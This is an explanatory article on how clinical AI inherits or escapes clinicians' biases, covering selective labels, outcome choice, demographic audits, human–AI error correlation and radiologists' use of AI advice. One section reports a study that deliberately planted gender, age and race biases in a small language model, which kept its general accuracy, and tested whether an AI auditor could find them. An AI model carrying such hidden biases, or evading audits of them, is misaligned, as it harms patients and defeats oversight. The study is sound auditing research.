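Developers also train language models on written cases and worked explanations, and these shape what the models treat as a typical patient. Another model may have written them. Young and Matthews cite research in which GPT-4 produced stereotyped patient descriptions that did not reflect the real demographic diversity of people with each condition. Training a model on such cases could pass on a stereotype that no clinician had expressed. When clinicians write the explanations, they may already know the diagnosis, so they may go straight to it and leave out the alternatives. A model trained on explanations like these learns to produce explanations that show premature closure.

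### Two groups with the same illness

Ordinary evaluation doesn't reveal this kind of bias, as a small example shows. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who are ill, and clinicians test 80 of the ill people in the first group and 50 in the second. If the test is always right and anyone without a positive result counts as healthy, 8% of the first group and 5% of the second would be recorded as ill.

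A model that matches these records perfectly will rate the second group as lower risk, although the true risk is 10% in both. Its test score won't reveal the error, because the test cases come from the same records. Checking each group separately won't reveal it either, since the model's predictions match the recorded rates of 8% in the first group and 5% in the second.

Models that reproduce the bias score higher on this test. A model that used only each person's group would have an AUROC of 0.56 on these records, while one that correctly gave everyone the same risk would score 0.50.

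The error can also grow. Suppose the hospital decides to test people whose predicted risk is above 6%, and clinicians become more reluctant to test the second group as a result. If they now find only 25 of the 100 ill people, the next version of the model will learn a risk of 2.5% for that group.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because labels exist only for patients whom a clinician chose to test or treat. Training only on people who had the test, to avoid this problem, can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose clinicians tested 400 people in the first group, of whom 80 were ill, and 200 in the second, of whom 50 were ill. The illness rates among those tested are then 20% and 25%, so the second group now looks riskier.

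| What happens to untested people | Risk in first group | Risk in second group |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as healthy | 8% | 5% |
| Left out of training | 20% | 25% |
| Tested as well | 10% | 10% |

The cleanest solution is to test some of the untested people at random. In this example, 20 of the 600 untested people in the first group are ill (3.3%), compared with 50 of the 800 in the second (6.3%). But a sample of 200 from each group would include only about 7 and 12 ill people, too few to be confident that the groups differ. It would also mean testing 400 people whose clinicians saw no need for it, which is hard to justify if the test is invasive.

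### Missed heart attacks

Emergency physicians face this problem with suspected heart attacks. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist inserts a thin tube into the heart's arteries and injects dye to find a blockage. It can cause kidney failure or a stroke, so performing it on randomly chosen patients would be hard to defend.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, looked for mistakes in these testing decisions without assuming that either the physicians or their model was right. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Physicians tested patients after 2.9% of visits, by catheterization or with a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder. The model used 16,405 variables available at the start of the visit to predict whether a test would lead to treatment for a blockage.

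Finding unnecessary tests was fairly easy because the tested patients had results. Among patients whose data weren't used to train the model, 1% of tests in the lowest-risk tenth led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest-risk tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common threshold for good value. Testing as a whole looked worthwhile, at about $90,000 per year of life saved, because the average combined the wasteful tests with more valuable ones.

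Missed tests were harder to find. If the model's predictions had been right, testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that physicians found. The researchers considered this implausible. Physicians had seen and spoken to the patients, and knew things the model did not. Some patients had recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs), and when the researchers added these, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients. A developer who filled in the missing labels with the model's predictions would have blamed physicians for many mistakes they hadn't made.

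Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the model only to choose which untested patients to study, then counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage among them within 30 days. Widely used clinical rules suggest considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among eligible untested patients overall, but 15.6% in the highest-risk group, which made up 0.15% of the untested. The four highest-risk groups, together 6.9% of the untested, all had rates above that threshold.

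Physicians seem to have overlooked the risk, rather than recognizing it and deciding that these patients were too frail to treat. Anyone with a suspected heart problem should at least get an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, but 4.3% of the highest-risk patients who had neither the test nor an ECG had one of these events.

The researchers also used a natural experiment. Staff tested more patients on some emergency shifts than on others, and a patient's shift depended on when they arrived. Among patients with the highest predicted risk, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the lowest-testing ones, a reduction of about a third. Across all patients, the difference was not significant. This comparison assumes that the shifts affected survival only through testing. Staff on high-testing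 shifts might have been better in other ways, but then we would expect lower-risk patients to have benefited too.

Some evidence suggests that physicians made these errors partly because they considered too few variables. The statistical model that best predicted their testing decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Physicians also gave too much weight to chest pain, the stereotypical symptom of a heart attack. A model trained to copy their decisions would learn to test too many people with chest pain and too few people whose risk came from many small signs.

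The evidence that physicians missed patients who needed testing is stronger than the estimates of how many they missed, which ranged from 16% to almost 100% of the number they tested. The study also still depends partly on clinicians' judgement, because it counts a test as positive if the patient then received a stent or bypass surgery, which is a cardiologist's decision.

### Learning from pain instead of grades

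Mullainathan and Obermeyer also worked with Emma Pierson and others on a study of knee X-rays that replaced the label itself, according to slides on the National Academies website. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse, or the grades may miss damage inside the knee.

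To find out, the researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray, without using the radiologists' grades. They trained it on 25,049 images from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 images from another 1,295. Patients reported their pain in a questionnaire about everyday movements, scored out of 100.

Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among patients with the same grade from radiologists, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grades explained 9% of it. Among patients with the same prediction from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the predictions explained 43% of it (95% confidence interval, 33% to 56%). The predictions also explained more of the pain gaps by income and education than the grades did.

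| Pain gap | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 8% | 30% |

A model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades could have matched them perfectly and still explained only 9% of the racial gap. Its score would have given no sign that the X-rays contained more information.

The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within racial and socioeconomic groups, which is good evidence that it wasn't predicting pain by recognizing a patient's race from the image. The mix of training patients also mattered. Networks trained on a diverse set explained on average 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while a network trained on the same number of images, none from Black patients, explained 2.3 times as much.

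Suppose surgeons considered a knee replacement for patients with severe pain and severe arthritis. If they judged the severity of arthritis by the network instead of the grades, and classified the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. But the researchers did not test whether those extra patients would benefit from surgery, and they couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using. The network also predicted individual patients' pain poorly, accounting for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades.

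The slides also suggest why more developers don't do this. Every hospital already stores X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' reports of pain are much harder to find.

### What outcomes get wrong

Both studies show that patient outcomes can expose a bias that clinicians share. But a model trained on outcomes can also misjudge risk, most directly because treatment changes those outcomes. Suppose 30% of patients with a severe infection would die without treatment, but physicians recognize the danger and treat all of them, which reduces deaths to 10%. Physicians leave patients with a milder infection untreated, and 12% of them die. A model trained on this data to predict death would rank the milder infection as more dangerous. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would stop treating the patients who most need it.

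Treatment could have affected the knee data as well. Black patients in that study had about twice the odds of taking opioids. If the drugs worked, those patients reported less pain than they would have without them, so the true gap may be larger than 10.6 points.

Many outcomes also take a long time to appear. The British screening study described earlier counted cancers found within 39 months. By then, a hospital may have changed its scanners, and some of the cancers may not have existed at the first scan. A shorter wait reduces both problems but misses slow diseases. Thirty days was reasonable for a heart attack but would be too short for most lung nodules.

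Outcome records can be selective in the same way as test results. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could count a harmful event other than death only if the patient came back to the same health system. If people in one group more often went elsewhere or stayed at home, more of their missed heart attacks would go uncounted, and the group would look healthier than it was.

Developers must also choose which recorded variable stands for the outcome. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, points out that a heart attack is a blocked artery to a physiologist, but that a model can only predict something in the data, such as a particular ECG pattern or a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Either is recorded only if a clinician orders the test. In the emergency data, only 11% of the patients whom physicians did not test for a blockage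 had a troponin result.

Medical cost is the best-known example of a badly chosen outcome. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find patients with the greatest need, but trained it to predict spending, assuming that sicker people cost more. Spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Young and Matthews describe this as racial bias on the scale of millions of patients.

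Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one receives $10,000 of care a year and the other receives $7,000 because appointments are harder for them to get. If the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the first gets extra help, even if both predictions are exactly right. This is the two-group example with spending in place of test results. The model learned who had received care, even though no clinician labelled the data.

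For these reasons, outcomes are often more useful for checking a standard than for replacing it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, for example, compare clinicians' decisions with a prediction and examine patients' outcomes where the two differ, allowing that the clinicians may have been right.

### Bias in current language models

Even if models can inherit clinicians' biases, today's models may not have done so. Young and Matthews tested 17 language models, some in several configurations, on descriptions of patients in pain. They varied only whether the patient was a man or a woman and which of four races the patient was. Sometimes they stated race and sex, and sometimes they gave only a name that suggested them. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid.

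In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about 70 would have looked significant by chance. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, all but one of the 238 differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point. The few differences that remained significant under a less strict correction, applied within each model, favoured Black patients.

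The models differed far more from each other. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. The hospital's choice of software could therefore affect a patient's pain treatment much more than the patient's race or sex.

The results for opioids are less reassuring than those for pain ratings. The smaller study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The gap between men and women in the emergency department was 11 points, so the study could have missed a model bias as large as that of those clinicians. No clinicians answered the same cases, so any comparison with human bias is indirect.

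The design also doesn't test for bias in the patient record itself, because the researchers gave every patient in a comparison the same history and observed behaviour. In a hospital, a clinician who takes one patient's pain less seriously may ask fewer questions and write a shorter note. When an early version of the cases included the patient's own pain rating, two of the four models repeated that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of responses. If a nurse recorded a lower number for some patients, these models would probably repeat it.

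Other audits have found larger effects. Young and Matthews cite FairMedQA, a set of medical questions on which the accuracy of 12 language models varied by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. They also cite their own earlier work on emergency triage, in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of five models' answers. But in another study they cite, repeating an identical question changed the decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases, depending on the model. Auditors who don't measure this inconsistency can mistake it for bias.

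Characteristics other than race and sex may also need checking, and may matter more. One triage audit that used patients' outcomes found that models gave harmfully low priority to some patients with a psychiatric history, no home or a record of substance use, but found no such effect for race, language or insurance. If other studies confirm this, a model could pass the usual demographic tests and still give too little priority to patients whom clinicians also tend to dismiss.

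### Planting a bias to see whether anyone finds it

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be unbiased or the audit may be weak. One way to distinguish these is to build a model with a known bias and see whether the audit detects it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. They installed three biases, each in separate copies of the model:

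- If the patient was a woman, the model favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis.
- If the patient was young, it favoured aggressive treatment.
- If the patient was Asian, it favoured a low dose or a mild drug.

The researchers invented these associations after consulting clinicians and did not measure them in real medical decisions. For each association, they trained the model on 1,500 multiple-choice cases in which they rewarded the biased answer, and 500 in which they changed the patient's group and rewarded the original answer. The biased answer was sometimes also correct, as it would be in practice.

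Accuracy tests could easily have missed the race bias. With one of the training methods, the biased models kept about 99% of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions, which rarely mention race and so rarely trigger the bias.

A second language model then acted as the auditor. It was told that the model might be biased, but not how. It received ten of the model's answers, could question the model for up to 15 turns, and then described any bias it found. Across 163 biased models, the auditor was best at identifying racial bias and worst at identifying age bias.

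The difference seems to come largely from what the models wrote. Wang and colleagues trained them only to choose answers, but asked them to explain their reasoning during testing. When a model chose the biased answer, its explanation openly used the patient's race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in only 9%. For example, one model justified the lowest dose for an Asian man by writing that genetic differences might affect his metabolism. The bias towards treating young patients aggressively appeared much less often in the explanations, perhaps because age is often a legitimate reason to treat someone differently.

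The auditor could also use tools that examine or alter the model's internal activity. These tools helped with the race bias, but one made the results for age slightly worse. In one case, altering the model led it to mention lithium, a drug not in the patient's record. In one attempt, the auditor then spent all its remaining questions on a supposed bias about bipolar disorder and never tested the patient's age.

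Detecting a real clinical bias would probably be harder. Wang and colleagues counted a model as biased by age or race only if it chose the biased answer at least 60% of the time for the target group and at most 30% of the time for others. For gender, the limits were 75% and 5%. The opioid gap in the emergency department was much smaller, 45% versus 56%, and an auditor with 15 questions would have almost no chance of noticing it.

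## Does a model that shares clinicians' errors still protect patients?

Audits can miss a bias, so hospitals usually count on the clinician in the loop to catch the errors that remain. But a clinician is unlikely to catch an error they would have made themselves. How well this protects patients therefore depends on how often the clinician and the model are wrong about the same patient, as well as how accurate each is.

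### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a clinician errs on 20% of cases and a model errs on 15%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%. More generally, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = p × q + φ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

where p and q are the two error rates and φ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.143, or about 10%.

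This clinician misdiagnoses 200 of 1,000 patients. If the clinician's and model's errors are unrelated, the model correctly diagnoses 170 of those 200, and each disagreement gives the clinician a reason to look again. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the model correctly diagnoses only 99. The model's overall accuracy is 85% in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

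A more accurate model can even protect patients less. Suppose a developer retrains the model to imitate clinicians more closely. Its error rate falls to 10%, but its errors now have a correlation of 0.5 with the clinician's. The table compares this humanlike model with the original, whose errors are independent of the clinician's, on 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

| | Independent model | Humanlike model |
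|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 150 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 80 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 170 | 120 |
| Only the model wrong | 120 | 20 |
| Share wrong when the two agree | 4% | 9% |

A clinician who always recognized whether they or the model was right would be wrong on 3% of cases with the independent model and 8% with the humanlike one. The 80 errors shared with the humanlike model are the hardest to catch, because the clinician and the model agree and nothing prompts a second look.

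### How different are the errors in practice?

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' errors with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors post cases for others to solve. The physicians gave 40,762 diagnoses, each a single answer or a ranked list. The researchers asked each model for its five most likely diagnoses for every case.

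Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their list in 49% of cases, and the models did so in 34% to 54%. When a model missed the diagnosis, a physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, most often in first place, compared with 51% of cases overall. These figures work out to an error correlation of about 0.3 for both the best and the worst model.

That was low enough that combining them helped. A formula gave each diagnosis points for its rank, as in the usual scoring of the dermatologists' lists, and weighted the points by the source's accuracy on other cases. One physician and one model together did better than either alone. The five models combined outperformed 85% of physicians, and adding one physician still improved their result. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

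The combination worked partly because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so a physician and a model who were both wrong seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first, and points accumulated on the correct one. This advantage would not apply to the faint shadow in the earlier example, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a second language model may be a poorer check on the first than a physician would be. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions about AI safety. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, compared with 0.60 between two models.

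Zöller and colleagues think their gains are probably an upper bound on those in a clinic, because the platform's editors may choose cases for their teaching value and leave out routine ones. The study also used early models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and physicians may have less to add to newer ones. Most importantly, the physicians never saw the models' answers. A formula combined the physicians' answers with the models', whereas in a clinic one person usually reads the model's output and decides.

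These language models learned from a great deal of human writing and still made somewhat different errors from physicians. But they were not trained specifically to match clinicians' attention or labels, which might make errors more alike. A direct test would train the same network with and without clinicians' gaze, or once on clinicians' labels and once on outcomes. Other clinicians would then read the same cases, and the researchers would compare everyone's errors using an outside standard such as CT. No such test has turned up, although one may exist. Kim and colleagues' two networks, one trained on report labels and the other on CT-confirmed labels, would be a start, but their training X-rays came from different countries.

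In theory, a model that imitates clinicians may protect patients less well from clinicians' mistakes. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, no single model can be best at both matching people's judgements and making up for their mistakes, as long as people are imperfect and the two goals call for different models. This is a useful warning, but the proof doesn't show how much protection patients would lose with a real diagnostic model.

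It also seems difficult to prompt a trained model to make different errors from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes forecasting experiments with prompts that told language models to correct human errors, take a contrary view or rely on different information. Several prompts shifted the correlation between the models' errors and people's, but it went from positive to negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. A negative correlation is a demanding goal, though, and a smaller positive one would still be useful.

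### What radiologists did with good advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when professionals receive advice from a model that is better than most of them. The August 2026 version covers 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. The researchers showed them the X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both the predictions and the history.

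Most of the radiologists (159) read different cases in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before rereading a case. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The AI was a *CheXpert* network, which used only the image. Five experienced chest radiologists, who had both the X-ray and the history, set the reference standard. A finding counted as present if their probabilities averaged above 50%.

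On the two main findings, the AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the reference standard. The gain from this extra information is modest, but it is a good reason to keep a radiologist involved.

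The average combined opposite effects. The AI's advice helped when it rated a finding as very unlikely, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident of a normal X-ray less accurate. Extra information should not make people's decisions worse on average if they use it correctly, because they can ignore it. So the radiologists must have combined the AI's evidence with their own incorrectly.

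### Counting the same evidence twice

To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how each radiologist's belief changed:

log(new odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the AI's output is if the finding is present than if it is absent. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would use the right likelihood ratio and have b = d = 1, where b is the weight given to the AI and d is the weight given to the radiologist's own opinion. If b is larger than d, the radiologist shows automation bias, and if b is smaller, automation neglect. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight compared with their own opinion.

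The radiologists also seem to have used the wrong likelihood ratio. If a radiologist and the AI have both responded to the same shadow, the AI's output tells the radiologist little that is new. The researchers compared versions of the model that did and did not allow for this overlap. The best fit came from a version in which radiologists treated the AI's output as separate evidence.

Suppose 10% of patients have a finding. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI also says 30%, based only on the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. But the AI's odds of 3 to 7 are 3.86 times the starting odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist who treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence and gave it full weight would multiply their own odds by 3.86 and arrive at 62%. With the fitted weights, the radiologist arrives at 40%. Automation neglect makes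 the error smaller, but the estimate is still higher than the evidence justifies.

If radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its advice could not make their decisions worse, because they would still move in the right direction, though not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own can make them go too far or in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by which of these outcomes they expected, then checked how the AI's advice changed the radiologists' error, meaning the gap between a radiologist's probability and the reference standard. That gap averaged 22 percentage points overall.

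| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost exactly cancel out, which fits the finding of no average gain.

It is less certain that radiologists' thinking resembles this formula. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from a photograph whether someone was over 21, before and after an AI told them which was more likely. A weighted version of Bayes' rule, similar to the one fitted to the radiologists, accounted for 42% of the predictable variation in how people changed their minds.

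A simpler rule captured 91%. Under this rule, people keep their belief if the AI agrees with it, and otherwise move part of the way to 50%. With the fitted weight, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the person is over 21 moves to 32% after hearing "more likely over 21". Someone at 70% stays there. However, the Bayesian formula was still the best of the three main models for 38% of participants.

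Kovach and colleagues also re-analysed the radiologists' data. When the AI's prediction was fairly certain, radiologists changed their probabilities more if it contradicted a firm opinion of theirs than if they had been unsure, much as people did with the photographs. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Both experiments found automation neglect, but the researchers compared the rules only on the photographs, where the AI gave a verdict instead of a probability, so the comparison doesn't show that the formula is wrong for radiologists.

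In the photograph study, half the participants learned how accurate the AI was, and they updated their beliefs in much the same way as the others. This matters for training clinicians because an overall accuracy figure doesn't tell them whether the AI has noticed anything they haven't.

### How much overlap is too much?

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when this kind of double counting makes advice harmful. It starts from the idea that an AI's value to a clinician is the improvement it makes possible beyond what the clinician already knows, which can be very different from the AI's accuracy.

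One of their examples is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The physician and the AI each detect 70% of cases and give a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them gives a result and it is positive, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both are positive and their errors are unrelated, it is 83%, which may be enough to start treatment. But if the AI and the physician always answer alike, as the two specialists might have done with the faint shadow, the probability is still 6.5%. A physician who mistakes their agreement for independent confirmation will believe it is 83%. Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

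In their general model, the physician and the AI each average a set of clues about a quantity, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the physician already has. A physician who ignores the overlap has an average squared error of

1/T + 2λa/T²

where a is how informative the AI's clues are, and T adds together a, the physician's own clues and what was known beforehand. The first term is the error the physician would have if the clues were all separate. The second is the penalty for overlap.

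Suppose all three sources are equally informative, each with a value of 1. The physician alone and the AI alone both have an error of 0.50. With the AI's advice, the physician's error falls to 0.40 if the overlap is 30% and to 0.49 if it is 70%. At 90% overlap, the error is 0.53, which is worse than having no advice.

Suppose a developer makes the AI 20% more informative, but in a way that raises the overlap from 30% to 70%. The AI's own error falls from 0.50 to 0.45, but the error of the physician it advises rises from 0.40 to 0.48. The humanlike model gave the same result, but this calculation also accounts for how the physician uses the advice.

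Amin and colleagues show that an AI's advice always helps if the overlap is below 50%. Above that, advice from a weak AI does harm. With an overlap of 70%, for example, the AI must be at least 80% as informative as the physician for its advice to help. Once it is about 6% more informative than the physician, it does better alone, so the two should work together only within a narrow range. With an overlap of 30%, the AI does better alone only when it is more than twice as informative as the physician. Above an overlap of 75%, working together is never the best option.

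They therefore recommend training AI to predict what people miss. Gaze supervision does nearly the opposite, though it could still help patients if it made the model much more accurate without making its errors overlap much more with clinicians' errors.

The thresholds are not ready for hospital use. The model assumes that physicians ignore the overlap completely but otherwise give the AI its proper weight, whereas the radiologists gave it far less. The researchers also leave measuring the overlap in real diagnosis to future work.

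### Radiologist or AI, but rarely both

If advice often fails to help, a hospital could instead divide the cases between the AI and radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated, for each level of the AI's prediction, whether to give the case to the AI, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the prediction. Like CoDoC, this is a form of deferral, but it adds assisted reading as a third option. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per case and tried a range of costs for a missed finding.

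For airspace opacity, a pale patch where something other than air fills part of the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100. Even if a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read only 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction.

When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its predictions were closer to the reference standard than the assessments of radiologists who had seen those predictions. Radiologists did better without the predictions when the AI was unsure. They also took about 4% longer when they had the AI's advice.

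The result depends heavily on how radiologists use advice. If they combined the evidence correctly, there would be no reason to hide the AI's predictions from them. At a cost of $10,000 per miss, the AI alone would then decide 21% of cases, and radiologists with the AI's help would read the rest. But the researchers calculated the result directly from the radiologists' performance in each condition, not from the belief formula, so the practical conclusion would hold even if the formula describes their psychology poorly.

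Another reason for caution is that the calculation deals with one finding at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. As with CoDoC, radiologists might also read differently once the AI chooses their cases. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion may not extend to generative AI, which can discuss a case instead of just giving a probability.

A more basic problem is that radiologists supplied both the reference standard and the AI's training labels. If the radiologist, the AI and the panel all overlook the same kind of lesion, the experiment counts all three as correct. The main results held up under several other versions of the standard, but every version used radiologists' opinions. The experiment can therefore measure how well a radiologist working with an AI matches a panel, but not how often all three are wrong about the same patient.

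### Telling who is right

Different errors help only if someone can tell which party is right, which weakens the case made for them so far. In the first table, the clinician disagrees with the independent model on 290 cases and with the humanlike one on 140. A clinician who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would be wrong on 17.5% of cases with the independent model and 15% with the humanlike one. Each figure is the average of the clinician's and the model's error rates, so the correlation between their errors doesn't affect it.

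If the clinician settles disagreements equally well with either model, the independent one is the better choice only when they settle more than two-thirds of them correctly. But the clinician could also accept everything the humanlike model says and be wrong on 10% of cases. To beat that error rate with the independent model, they would have to settle at least 76% of disagreements correctly.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who received AI advice corrected between 35% and 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses, depending on the physician. They also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. These rates are only indirect evidence of how well physicians can tell whether they or the AI is right, because the AI will also have been wrong in some of the cases they initially misdiagnosed.

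The possible gain from combining people and AI also varies. On the questions in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, always choosing correctly between the people's answer and the model's would have been over ten percentage points more accurate than either alone. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that optimally combining a radiologist's opinion with the AI's would give an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

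Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting another expert only when the physician and the language models disagree, or when the physician isn't confident. If a second clinician settled 80% of the disagreements correctly, the overall error rate would be 8.8% with the independent model and 10.8% with the humanlike one. The independent model would then be safer, but it would require 290 extra readings per 1,000 patients, compared with 140 for the humanlike model.

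But 80% is probably optimistic, because the disputed cases will tend to be difficult and the second clinician may have the same blind spots as the first. A CT scan or a biopsy would be more reliable where one is available and worth the risk. Otherwise the clinician has only the case and the model's output, and would need some other sign of which diagnosis to believe, such as a faulty step in the model's explanation.

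## Does familiar reasoning help a clinician check the model?

The best safety argument for imitating clinicians' reasoning is that clinicians can check familiar reasoning. A model that reasons like a clinician may share some of the clinician's errors, but a reviewer who knows how to check each step should catch more of the model's other errors. The safety case for GazeX rests on a version of this argument.

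### Concepts that a medical team can discuss

*Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors*, a 2025 comment in Nature by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, starts from the meetings at which specialists plan treatment for complex diseases such as cancer. Few of the specialists can interpret each other's raw data, so they talk in shared concepts, such as the tumour's stage or the patient's frailty. Banerji and colleagues want AI to justify its predictions in the same terms.

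They find the usual alternatives inadequate. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced a prediction. It can reveal that a model relied on pen marks beside a mole, but if it highlights the mole itself, even an experienced clinician may not know whether those pixels mean anything. Models built from fixed rules are easy to follow but tend to do badly on complicated cases, where clinicians most need help.

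Their preferred design is the concept bottleneck model, which estimates each concept from the image and then computes the diagnosis from those estimates. Suppose such a model scores a mole from 0 to 1 for asymmetry (a), irregular border (b) and uneven colour (c), and computes the log odds of melanoma as

2a + 2b + 1.5c − 3

With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the log odds are 0.7, a probability of 67%. A dermatologist who can see that the border is smooth sets the border score b to 0, and the probability falls to 29%. The dermatologist could not make this correction if the model gave only a verdict or a saliency map.

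Banerji and colleagues write that a team that sees an incorrect tumour stage knows immediately not to rely on the prediction. That is true only if the team already knows the correct stage. If the model learned to score borders from dermatologists' labels, it may misjudge the same borders that the reviewing dermatologist misjudges, and the dermatologist then won't notice the error.

The concepts may also not capture all of the model's reasoning. A score of 0.80 can carry more information than "irregular border", and training could shift the scores slightly to encode something else that predicts melanoma. Some versions add a separate channel for "unknown concepts", meaning anything useful that the named concepts leave out. Developers can then flag predictions that depend heavily on this channel. But a clinician can check less of the reasoning as more of the model's accuracy comes from this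 channel.

### Testing for a critical symptom

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, take the more formal approach of proving which features a model's answer depends on. An abductive explanation is a set of the patient's features, none of them unnecessary, that guarantees the model's answer whatever the other features are.

Suppose a simple model diagnoses a collapsed lung whenever an X-ray shows either a chest drain or a lung edge that has pulled away from the chest wall. If a patient has both, the diagnosis has two abductive explanations, "drain" and "lung edge", because each is enough by itself to produce it.

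Sonna and Grastien compare these explanations with a critical property, a combination of symptoms or findings enough for a clinician to make the diagnosis. The model's diagnosis counts as aligned with clinical reasoning only if every abductive explanation includes the critical property. To check this, the program ignores the critical features and tests whether the rest still guarantee the diagnosis. If the lung edge is the critical property, the simple model fails the check because the drain guarantees the diagnosis without it.

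Three small models were tested on public datasets. On 180 breast tumour cases with the critical property, every model gave the expected positive answer, but the best was aligned on only about 14% of them. On 37 heart disease cases, the models again gave the expected answer every time, but about 6% to 14% of the diagnoses were misaligned.

Correct answers are therefore weak evidence of how a model reached them. But a misaligned diagnosis isn't necessarily a bad one, because the model may have found a second good reason. To allow for this, Sonna and Grastien propose a looser rule that requires only one explanation with the critical property. However, the collapsed-lung model would pass under this rule even though a drain alone still triggers its diagnosis. Someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether the other explanations are good reasons or shortcuts.

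Clinicians also didn't choose the critical properties in this study. The researchers found them by searching the training data for combinations of features that appeared only in positive cases. For breast tumours, the combination was low values for texture and for concave points, which measure indentations in the outlines of cell nuclei. That is a strange sign of cancer, since smooth outlines usually suggest a benign tumour. The 357 cases they count as positive, out of 569, may be the benign ones, in which case the test compared the models with a sign of a benign tumour.

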